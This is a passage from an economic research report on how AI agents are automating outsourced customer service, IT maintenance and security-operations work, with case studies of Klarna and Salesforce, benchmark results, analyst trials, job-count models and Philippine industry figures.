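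The main obstacle was the clients, many of whom had old computer systems and poor data and were unwilling to pay for automation before they knew it would work. Contractors sometimes ran a small trial to convince them. In *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs* (Calimag, 2026), Paul Carvouni, who runs Salesforce's business in South-East Asia, said outsourcing companies would have to redesign their operations instead of adding AI to existing ones. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software for such redesigns, but an AI agent that cannot open a client's refund system does have to hand every refund to a worker.

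### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case of AI replacing customer service workers. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time workers (Fortune, 2024). Klarna also said the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to two (The Star, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

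Klarna bought its customer service from large contractors and employed no customer service workers itself, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. The 700 jobs were therefore with contractors, although people often describe this as Klarna firing its own staff. Klarna's needs had dropped from about 3,000 workers to a little over 2,000, and it expected to spend $40 million less with the contractors that year, or about $57,000 for each of the 700. That is far more than a call-centre worker earns in Manila. A client deciding whether to use AI compares the cost of AI with the contractor's bill, which includes offices, managers and profit as well as wages.

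In May 2025, Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot scheme to recruit people to work remotely at hours they chose, which he compared to driving for Uber. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "still AI-first" and that, apart from hiring these freelancers, it was not replacing employees who left. By November, Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive, a trade publication. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said the company was recruiting its keenest customers to answer questions part-time (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*).

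The new jobs may not go to the places that lost the old ones. When the scheme began, CX Dive reported that one of its aims was to replace the thousands of workers Klarna still used through contractors. A city with a Klarna contractor could therefore lose work first to the chatbot and then to Klarna customers working from home.

Klarna's accounts make the chatbot's effect look less dramatic. The company's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to share prospectus figures reported by Fintech Takes. More than half of that fall came before the chatbot's launch. In the third quarter of 2025, this spending rose to $50 million from $42 million a year earlier, but Klarna had 32% more active customers, so it spent about 10% less on each.

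### Salesforce

Salesforce, an American software company, put its own AI agent, Agentforce, on its customer help site in early 2025. That September, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) quoted Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as saying he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". The AI agent and the human workers had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with almost the same customer satisfaction.

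Reports later claimed that Salesforce regretted the cuts because Agentforce was unreliable. The company denied this in February 2026, telling Bacudo (2026), in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*, that it had moved people from support into sales and other work, and had not replaced 4,000 roles with AI. Salesforce says it redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers and left other roles unfilled when they became vacant.

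Those statements are compatible with Benioff's figures. If hundreds of people moved to other roles and support had 4,000 fewer staff, most of the reduction must have happened in other ways, such as attrition. Attrition is much easier on existing staff than mass redundancy, but a city that relies on support jobs still loses one each time a vacancy goes unfilled. A support worker's new sales role may also be in another city.

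### How many contacts does AI resolve?

Salesforce said in 2026 that Agentforce resolved 63% of 2.6 million conversations within months of its launch. Klarna reported a similar figure for 2025, two-thirds of all customer inquiries. Both had reasons to publicise a high number, since Salesforce sells Agentforce and Klarna was preparing to sell shares.

A chat can end without solving the customer's problem. On Taobao, 38% of chats with human workers led to another contact about the same problem within three days. If customers returned at the same rate after Agentforce had "resolved" their problem, its lasting resolution rate would be 39%, not 63%. Klarna said that repeat inquiries fell by 25% after it introduced its chatbot, so customers may return less often after dealing with AI than with a person.

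The share of contacts also exaggerates the share of work, because AI takes the quick ones. Suppose a centre gets 60 simple requests that take three minutes each and 40 harder ones that take 12. If AI handles all the simple requests, it resolves 60% of contacts but saves only 27% of the workers' time. Klarna's own numbers show a similar gap. Its chatbot took two-thirds of chats, but 700 workers are only 23% of the 3,000 it used to need. (Some of the 3,000 may have answered phone calls or emails, which would also widen the gap.)

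### Which tasks are most automated?

Tasks are generally easier to automate if the information is already on a screen and a mistake is cheap to put right. No survey covers all the tasks in these two lines of work, so this order, from most to least automated, is partly a judgement:

1. Password resets, balance checks and questions about where an order is. Older software could already do many of these, and the answer is either in the database or it isn't.
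2. Call summaries. The software has the whole transcript, and an error rarely costs the customer anything.
3. Copying and checking details on standard forms. The claim or invoice has to match other records, so the software can spot most of its own mistakes.
4. Coding simple medical records. Firms have years of past charts to train AI on, but they still check a sample because a wrong code can be expensive.
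5. Ordinary refunds and exchanges. AI can apply the policy, but many clients have old systems that it cannot use, or don't want it to spend their money.
6. Diagnosing technical faults. Customers describe the problem badly and may need to try several fixes, so AI often advises a worker instead of taking the call.
7. Coding long or complicated hospital treatment. Several doctors' notes may conflict, and finding out what happened can mean asking them.
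8. Complaints, suspected fraud and disputed claims. Someone may be lying, the rules may not settle the matter, and the client wants a person to be responsible for the decision.

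## What AI agents do in IT services and security operations

IT services work suits AI agents well because code and error messages are text, and an agent can often run a program to check whether its fix worked. By late 2026, agents can write, test and convert large amounts of code with little help. People still supply knowledge of the client's systems, work out what the client wants and take responsibility for failures. In security monitoring, agents gather most of the evidence about an alert, and an analyst usually decides what it means.

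### Five kinds of IT work

An American insurer might pay a contractor in Hyderabad to look after its software. Much of that work is maintenance, which means correcting faults and making small changes to programs already in use. For example, a customer who moved from Ohio to Texas in June might get a bill that charges the Ohio rate for the whole year. An engineer might spend a day reproducing the fault and tracing it through the code. An AI agent can start from the customer's complaint, find the faulty lines and write a correction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, can work across several codebases and finds causes that earlier models missed.

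An agent may not be able to distinguish a system's faults from its deliberate oddities. For example, a state regulator may have required a strange billing rule 15 years ago, and only one engineer may remember why.

Before a change goes live, testers check that it works and hasn't broken anything else. Agents can write the tests, run them, and click through the insurer's website as a customer would. Fable 5.2 scores 89% on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs through the screen. People still have to specify the correct result, because an agent that misunderstands the rule about moving house when it writes the code will probably make the same mistake in the test, and the faulty code will pass.

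Migration means moving an old system to a newer language or platform, which can occupy a large team for months. When Anthropic launched an earlier model, Fable 5, in June 2026, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to migrate a 50-million-line code base in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months. But Stripe is a software company that knows its own code. The insurer may have customer records in undocumented formats, and it has to run the old and new systems side by side until it is sure they produce the same bills. Agents therefore speed up the rewriting of code much more than the project as a whole.

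The help desk helps the client's employees when they can't log in or need a new program, for example. Software already handles password resets. For harder requests, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites a laboratory study in which IT administrators with an AI assistant worked 31% faster and were 35% more accurate. Somebody still has to replace a broken laptop, and a manager has to approve access to confidential files.

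New development means building software that doesn't exist yet. Early AI assistants made programmers somewhat faster. In one field study that Bono and colleagues cite, programmers who used them completed 26% more tasks. Fable 5.2 can work for days on a loosely defined project and coordinate hundreds of other agents. Finding out what the client wants may then be harder than building it. If the insurer's claims department wants to pay customers within an hour and its fraud department wants a week to investigate, someone has to get them to agree.

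### What the contractor still supplies

Much of the remaining work is integration, or making separate systems work together. When the insurer hires a claims adjuster, it has to add her to payroll, create an email account and give her access to some customers' files but not others. An agent needs permission to use every system involved, and each has its own rules. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scores 51% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54%, far below the OSWorld score. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but agents seem better at operating one program than at completing a process that involves several.

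Clients also want someone they can hold liable. If a faulty update stops the insurer paying claims for two days, the insurer can seek compensation from the contractor, but it cannot sue an AI agent. A contractor may therefore keep a contract even after agents have taken over most of the work. But it needs money, insurance and some senior engineers to accept liability, not 300 programmers, so clients' demand for liability protects the contractor's revenue more than jobs in Hyderabad.

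Contractors can also sell help with AI itself. *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work* (Punit, 2026) reports that Indian companies that have run Western firms' technology for decades now want to help American companies put AI into use. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that IT services companies were adapting faster than call centres, partly because they can build AI tools to sell alongside their other services. It is far from clear whether this work would employ as many people as maintenance does.

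### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Most of the projects came from freelancers who sold the researchers examples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, each with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. They include animating a pair of earbuds, redesigning a bathroom and building a web game. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

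An agent gets the instructions and files and has to complete the project without asking questions. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work follows the instructions at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that the agent passes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Around 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, 18% had corrupted files, and one video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the rate for its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

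Part of the increase may come from a better test setup. In the mid-2026 tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. An employer could provide all of these, so the higher rates are probably closer to what agents can do at work.

The index is a poor guide to long outsourcing contracts, mainly because it leaves out work such as keeping an insurer's billing system running for five years. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended contractor roles, teamwork, projects that require talking with the client, and anything that involves the client's live systems. They also excluded software testing, customer service and technical support. None of the 23 categories in the final set covers network administration, databases or information security.

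The index could also understate what agents can do in IT services. Much of the index consists of video, 3D models and other visual design, while a maintenance engineer works mostly with code, which AI handles better. A project's length also doesn't seem to be a barrier in itself. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer, although even the longest was a single piece of work with a clear end.

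A 41% automation rate doesn't mean that a contractor can cut 41% of its staff, because someone has to check every project unless the contractor knows in advance which ones the agent will get right. This checking is difficult to automate. In a test for the index, an AI judge passed two to three times as many projects by two newer models as human judges did.

The index also gives a rough idea of how much low wages reduce the saving from automation. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If an engineer costs an employer $8 an hour, 11.5 hours of work costs $92, which is less than an agent that used its whole budget. At $60 an hour, the same work would cost $690.

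### An alert's path through a security operations centre

Suppose a laptop in a Texas hospital contacts an internet address that criminals have used to collect stolen passwords. Security software sends an alert to a tier 1 analyst at the hospital's contractor, perhaps in Manila. The analyst checks the address's reputation, searches the hospital's records for the laptop that contacted it, and finds out who owns the laptop. The analyst then closes the alert as harmless or passes it on. Analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and very few turn out to be real break-ins.

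If the alert looks serious, a tier 2 analyst works out what happened and stops the attack. They might discover that a nurse opened a fake invoice, then disconnect her laptop and reset her password. Tier 3 analysts deal with the most serious or unfamiliar attacks. They take malicious software apart, look for intruders that no alert has caught, and rewrite the detection rules to catch similar attacks sooner.

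Agents are taking over tier 1 first. They can do nearly all of its searching and report-writing, and they close some alerts without an analyst seeing them. At tier 2, they can summarise an incident and suggest a response, but a person usually decides whether to take a step such as disconnecting a hospital computer, which could interrupt someone's treatment. Tier 3 has the least routine work, though agents may already have much of the technical skill. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved security teams, scored 90% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Senior analysts' jobs may therefore depend more on whether clients trust agents with their systems than on whether agents can do the work.

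### What happened when analysts used AI

The most detailed account of an agent in daily use comes from the security operations centre of a large American university. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied the centre for 14 months, and two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts. They found that analysts spent most of their time copying details between systems and little of it deciding whether an alert was real. So they built an agent that gathered the evidence and drafted a report, but could not change anything in the university's systems.

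Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They kept all or part of its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Of 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule, which flags a tool that can hide an intruder's connection. The analysts knew that students often use this tool for their own projects, but the agent had no way to look that up.

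Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent cut the time per alert by 30–50% for the analysts who used it most. They compared recorded times with analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, so the saving is approximate. Analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and three people handled 100 of the 108. The study is better evidence of how analysts and the agent divide the work than of how much time another centre would save. A contractor that watches dozens of clients knows less about each one than these analysts knew about their university, so it may have less to add to an agent's report.

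Microsoft has tested an agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 167 professional analysts were given 25 emails each. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the list. A third group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved.

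Bono calculated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and, like Microsoft's product, closes every email it considers harmless. If it were right only 80% of the time and more of the emails were malicious, the figure would fall to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the agent's sorting, which removes tier 1 work by sparing analysts the harmless emails. For example, if 12 of 100 reported emails are malicious, a perfect agent leaves an analyst only those 12 to read. The rest of the gain came from the agent's verdicts and explanations, which help analysts work faster.

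The trial also measured how analysts performed when the agent was wrong. Analysts who saw it label a malicious email harmless missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Bono concludes that there is little point in asking people to review emails the agent has cleared. But since analysts without AI missed far fewer of these attacks, a client could instead have someone check a sample of cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

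Older studies of AI assistants, rather than agents, found smaller gains. Bono and colleagues compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't, using 95,522 security incidents from 2024. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents 30% faster relative to the others. There was no clear difference in the first two months, and the third-month result was only just statistically significant. Organisations also chose whether to adopt, so the adopters might have improved anyway, for example because of a bigger security budget.

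*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were 26% faster and 7% more accurate with the assistant. Microsoft sells these products and ran all three studies. The university's results are a useful comparison because its researchers built their own agent around a fairly small model and still saved a good deal of time.

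### Fewer analysts, or more work?

At least one large security company has linked job cuts to AI. In May 2025, the American firm CrowdStrike announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, told staff that AI was reducing the company's need to hire. CrowdStrike mainly sells software, and the 500 jobs were spread across the company, so the cuts don't show how many analysts AI replaced.

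Making analysts faster won't necessarily reduce the number employed, because many security operations centres cannot keep up with their alerts. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Suppose a centre receives 3,000 alerts a day and its staff can investigate only 1,000. If agents tripled each analyst's output, the same staff could investigate them all. But if an agent closes most alerts by itself, the centre can clear its backlog and still need fewer analysts.

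AI is also creating work by finding flaws in software. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

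The use of AI to find flaws has already created some jobs. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an Anthropic model had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Installing fixes on a live system is slow, careful work. Hendrix and Faler say the November 2026 outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggest that companies were causing failures by rushing fixes.

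Twice as many flaws does not mean twice as much work, because a company only has to fix the software it uses, and one update can correct dozens of flaws. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, so a company can deal with the dangerous ones first. Most of the extra work is maintenance and testing rather than watching alerts, so it may support jobs at an IT contractor in Pune for a few years but does little for a tier 1 analyst in Manila whose alerts now go to an agent.

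### Where the security centres are

Outsourced security monitoring mostly takes place in cities that already do other outsourced work. Indian IT contractors sell it from Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune alongside software maintenance. The Japanese security company Trend Micro has long had a large office in Metro Manila. In Eastern Europe, Cisco has run a security operations centre in Kraków, and Infosys opened one in Bucharest in 2019.

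San Antonio specialises in security because it has the headquarters of the US Air Force's cyber forces and a large National Security Agency site, and Northern Virginia does because many of its contractors serve the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Much of this work requires a security clearance, so employers cannot send it to Manila, but an AI agent running on a government computer could do some of it.

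Official statistics don't show how many people work in outsourced security operations in any of these places. The international list of occupations puts computer security specialists in a leftover category with other database and network professionals. The United States does count information security analysts by metropolitan area, and the Washington area, which includes Northern Virginia, has the most. But that occupation also includes people who design defences or check compliance with security rules, and the count doesn't separate contractors from a company's own staff.

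There are probably few of these jobs compared with those in call centres or software maintenance. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so a centre with 40 desks employs around 200. Even a city with 50 centres of that size would have only 10,000 such jobs, or 0.2% of employment if it had 5 million workers and 1% if it had a million. The university that Banstola and colleagues studied managed with two full-time analysts, two managers and 10 to 20 part-time students.

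Probably none of these regions, therefore, depends on outsourced security monitoring alone. The greater danger is that a city loses these jobs and other IT jobs at the same time. In Bengaluru or Hyderabad, the contractors that employ security analysts also employ people in maintenance, testing and help desks, so a laid-off analyst could be looking for work just as those teams stop hiring.

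## How automated tasks become fewer jobs, or more, in a city

When AI becomes able to do part of a job, the city where people do that job loses jobs or income only when clients spend less or contractors hire fewer people. That can take years, and in the meantime cheaper service may bring in new work. Whether the city ends up with fewer jobs or more depends mainly on how much new work there is and where clients send it.

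### From an AI agent to a city's jobs

Suppose an American insurer pays a contractor in Manila to process claims, and an AI agent can now handle the simple ones. The insurer first has to test the agent, connect it to old computer systems and find money for it in next year's budget. Many companies are slow to do this. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the ILO by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), cites US census data showing that only about 12% of large businesses used AI in production by late 2025.

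The insurer may also have signed a contract that runs for several more years. Sridhar Mantha, who runs a generative AI services business, says contracts take years to catch up with changes in AI that happen within months (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*). Some clients now renegotiate early. The research firm Gartner says this is becoming more common but is not yet widespread, and that most of these clients are large companies that can measure what AI saves.

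When the insurer cuts its order, the contractor can move staff to another client's work. In the Philippines, it can also put them on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment (Ammachchi, 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). The city's shops and landlords may lose income later still, because people who lose a job often live on savings for a while.

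These delays add up. If an agent is good enough in November 2026 but the insurer takes six months to test it, the contract then has 18 months left, and the contractor uses floating status for six months after that, workers might not lose their jobs until May 2029. The delay would be much shorter if the contract were about to expire.

### Counting the jobs

The number of jobs in a city that do a given kind of outsourced work is

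L = h × D × (1 − a) / p

where D is the total volume of work that clients want done, h is the city's share of it, a is the share that AI completes alone, and p is the amount of work each person does.

Say clients need a million claims processed a year and send 10% of them to one city, where each worker processes 1,000. The city has 100 jobs. Now the volume rises by 10%, AI completes 30% of the claims alone, and each worker processes 15% more, which is the average gain that support workers got from an AI assistant at the American software company. The city receives 110,000 claims, its workers handle 77,000 of them at 1,150 each, and it needs 67 people. As a multiple of the original number of jobs, that is

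1.10 × 0.70 / 1.15 = 0.67

or a fall of one-third. To keep every job, the volume would have to rise by 64%, since 1.15 / 0.70 is 1.64. The rise needed grows quickly as AI does more. If AI completed half the claims, the volume would have to rise by 130%, and if it completed 80%, by 475%.

The city's share matters as much as the total. If this city won contracts from a rival and raised its share from 10% to 12%, it would have 80 jobs instead of 67, and the rival would have fewer.

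In practice, a has to be a share of working time, not of cases, because AI handles the quick cases first. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone estimates the four quantities. These also affect one another. For example, when AI completes more of the work, the price may fall, and clients may then order more.

### Why newcomers lose first

A contractor can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, 30% of whom leave each year (an assumed figure). If it stops hiring the 300 replacements it normally would, it will have 700 staff a year later. The one-third fall in the example would take less than 14 months.

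The people who lose most are the 300 who would have got those jobs, many of them straight out of school or university. Layoff counts don't include them. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes unfilled vacancies, which gradually shrink a group of young workers, from dismissals, which affect people who have already started.

A hiring freeze is less likely to avoid dismissals when every contractor in the city has one. Many people who leave a call centre presumably go to another, and they will stay where they are if nobody else is recruiting. If attrition fell to 15%, the same one-third cut would take about two and a half years, and a contractor that wanted to cut jobs faster would have to dismiss people.

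### Who keeps the savings?

Outsourcing contractors have traditionally charged either for each hour worked, in a time-and-materials contract, or an agreed sum for the project, in a fixed-price contract. In an outcome-based contract, the client pays only for what it uses or for results, such as each invoice processed. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) reports that Indian IT companies are signing somewhat more outcome-based contracts because of AI, although these contracts still bring in a small part of revenue.

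Outcome pricing, in which the client pays for the result instead of by the hour, probably speeds up automation. Suppose AI lets three engineers do work that used to take five, and the contractor charges $50,000 a year for each. If the client pays by the hour, its annual bill drops from $250,000 to $150,000, so the contractor has little reason to introduce AI unless the client insists. If the client pays $250,000 for the result, the contractor keeps what it saves on the two engineers until the client demands a lower price.

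It has spread furthest in business processes, perhaps because a paid invoice is easier to define than good software. Malik reports that 45% of Cognizant's BPO contracts use it, while Infosys has seen no significant increase. The chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, puts the share at about 80% in its finance, human resources and other business services segment, according to the Reuters article *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026).

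Clients are also demanding lower prices. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian contractor, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that clients want the same work for 25–30% less. According to people familiar with two other deals, Cognizant and Daimler Truck would split the savings from AI, and the German utility E.ON would pay HCLTech nothing for the first year, then amounts that depend on efficiency gains and other results.

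Some contractors promise savings they have yet to achieve. Mohit Joshi, the head of Tech Mahindra, said that rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing prices on that basis. He competes with these companies, so he has a reason to call their bids irrational, but Infosys also says it has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. If each worker does 75% more and the volume of work stays the same, a contractor needs 43% fewer people. A contractor that has already guaranteed its price on that assumption has to cut about that many staff or lose money, even if AI raises productivity by less than expected.

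### Cheaper service and the wage gap

Lower prices could bring more work offshore. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan suggests that Philippine firms might win new clients or larger contracts from existing ones. He adds that demand might instead grow only slightly, in which case fewer people would be needed to handle it.

How much demand grows probably depends on the kind of work. The number of insurance claims depends on how many people break a wrist or crash a car, and cheaper processing doesn't change that. But most companies have a long list of software repairs and improvements they have never been able to afford, so cheaper programming could lead them to order more. A shop's customer service might fall somewhere in between. Making it cheaper to answer complaints won't bring in many more of them, but the shop might start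 answering the phone at night.

The volume of work has to rise a lot to save every job, by 64% in the earlier example. If prices fell by 30%, clients would have to spend about 15% more in total than before, since 1.64 × 0.70 is about 1.15. The head of TCS says new work has so far made up for the revenue the company has lost to AI. The stockbroker Systematix is more cautious about the industry as a whole. It expects price pressure on traditional services in the near to medium term even as demand for AI projects grows, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

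AI could also eliminate the savings from sending work abroad. Suppose a process needs 100 people, who each cost $50,000 a year in Ohio and $15,000 in Manila, and managing a distant centre costs an extra $1 million a year. Offshoring saves $3.5 million in wages, or $2.5 million overall. If AI leaves work for only 20 people, the wage saving drops to $700,000. Unless the client can manage the centre for less than that, it is better off bringing the work home, and Manila loses the remaining 20 jobs too.

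But the remaining 20 jobs are likely to be harder and pay more. If each costs $90,000 in Ohio and $25,000 in Manila, offshoring still saves $1.3 million in wages, and the work stays in Manila. A city's prospects depend partly on whether its workers can handle difficult cases as well as workers in the client's country.

There is little evidence that clients are moving outsourced work back to their home countries. Industry executives told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that they were losing some contracts because customers used AI to do the work themselves. But many of these customers own centres in India, so the work may not return to America. If a bank moves work from a contractor in Hyderabad to its own office there, the contractor loses revenue but the city may keep the jobs. Legal limits on offshoring, which US politicians have proposed, could also send work back to America, regardless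 of AI.

### Philippine revenue and jobs

The Philippine industry's revenue rose 6%, from $38.0 billion in 2024 to $40.3 billion in 2025, and its workforce grew 4%, from 1.82 million to 1.89 million, according to the trade body IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026). Revenue per worker therefore rose about 2%, from $20,900 to $21,300.

That 2% rise may not be due to AI, since revenue per worker rose by almost as much in 2022, before contractors could have used ChatGPT. The figures are also in dollars and aren't adjusted for inflation, so higher prices alone could explain the increase. Because headcounts are rounded to the nearest 10,000, the true rise could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.9%.

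Revenue per worker is also a poor measure of automation because it depends on price. In the example, AI and faster work let each remaining job support 64% more output. Revenue per worker therefore rises by 64% if prices stay the same, by 15% if they fall by 30%, and not at all if they fall by 39%, even though much of the work no longer needs people. A 2% rise could mean that AI has done little so far, or that clients have received nearly all the savings through lower prices. The second explanation is hard to believe for 2025 at anything like the example's scale, because contractors whose prices had fallen by 39% would have needed 74% more work to increase their revenue by 6%.

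The totals show that any jobs the industry lost to AI by 2025 were fewer than those it added. As Punongbayan points out, they don't show how many it would have added without AI. Employment grew by 8% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. If it had grown by 7% again in 2025, the industry would have added about 60,000 more jobs than it did. AI may account for some of that difference, but so may weaker demand from American clients or their worries about new US rules.

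### What has happened to employment elsewhere

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles payroll for many American companies. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

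Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers' employment lagged in jobs that rely on written, standardised knowledge, as much outsourced work does. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that employment of the youngest customer service representatives and software developers has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older workers in these two occupations has grown.

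AI plausibly caused part of this gap, but 19% is probably too high an estimate of its effect. Merola and colleagues cite critics of an earlier version of the study, who noted that the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

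The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the American workforce and how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 it found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Its October analysis found none either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

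Yale's result is compatible with Stanford's. Workers aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of the Stanford sample, so even if all of them had held exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would have been only 1.4% of total employment. The US household survey is also too small to provide much information about exposed workers in a narrow age group, as the think tank Brookings notes.

Other American studies disagree about unemployment. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people were taking longer to find work, not because more were losing jobs. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, used Felten's exposure scores and found that unemployment rose 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 for the least exposed. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent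 College Graduates* (2026) found no significant increase among recent graduates in summer 2026. If AI is already affecting American employment, it seems to be doing so mainly through hiring.

The ILO review covers more countries and also finds little large-scale displacement. In Denmark, government records on the whole workforce showed that AI had essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80% said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Much of this evidence predates the AI agents of 2026, and the effects of those agents would barely show up yet because job losses come long after a new tool arrives.

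National statistics from rich countries would also miss many of the job losses that matter most to outsourcing cities. When an American company ends a contract in Manila, the jobs lost may all be in the Philippines, in which case neither ADP's records nor the US household survey would show them. The new national surveys in the ILO review come from Australia, Denmark, Germany, Korea, Kuwait, Britain and the United States, but none come from India or the Philippines.

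Online freelancing may be a closer comparison, since freelancers also work remotely for distant clients. Merola and colleagues report that demand for routine writing and translation on freelance platforms fell significantly after generative AI spread, and that less experienced freelancers lost work in exposed tasks. They caution that AI may replace people faster on these platforms than in ordinary employment. A client can stop hiring a freelance translator as soon as it starts using AI, whereas an insurer with a three-year contract usually has to wait or negotiate.

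## The Philippines: Metro Manila, Cebu and the provincial call-centre cities

Outsourced knowledge work provides about 4% of jobs in the Philippines but nearly a fifth of those in Metro Manila, if the industry's own figures are right. The industry was still growing in 2025, but by much less than it had forecast, and AI may have contributed to the shortfall.

### The industry in 2025

IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) puts employment at 1.89 million in 2025, or 17% of the world's IT-BPM workforce, and describes six segments:

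| Segment | Jobs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Contact centres and business processes | 1.68 million | $33.9 billion |
| IT and digital services | 190,000 | $6.1 billion |
| Animation | 8,400 | $85 million |
| Game development | 7,200 | $107 million |
| Health care services | 200,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Global capability centres | 270,000 | $8.7 billion |

These figures add up to 2.36 million jobs because some jobs are counted more than once. Contact centres and business processes, IT, animation and games alone come to 1.89 million, so IBPAP has presumably counted health care and global capability centres both separately and within those categories. Someone who checks claims in an American insurer's own Manila office could be counted three times.

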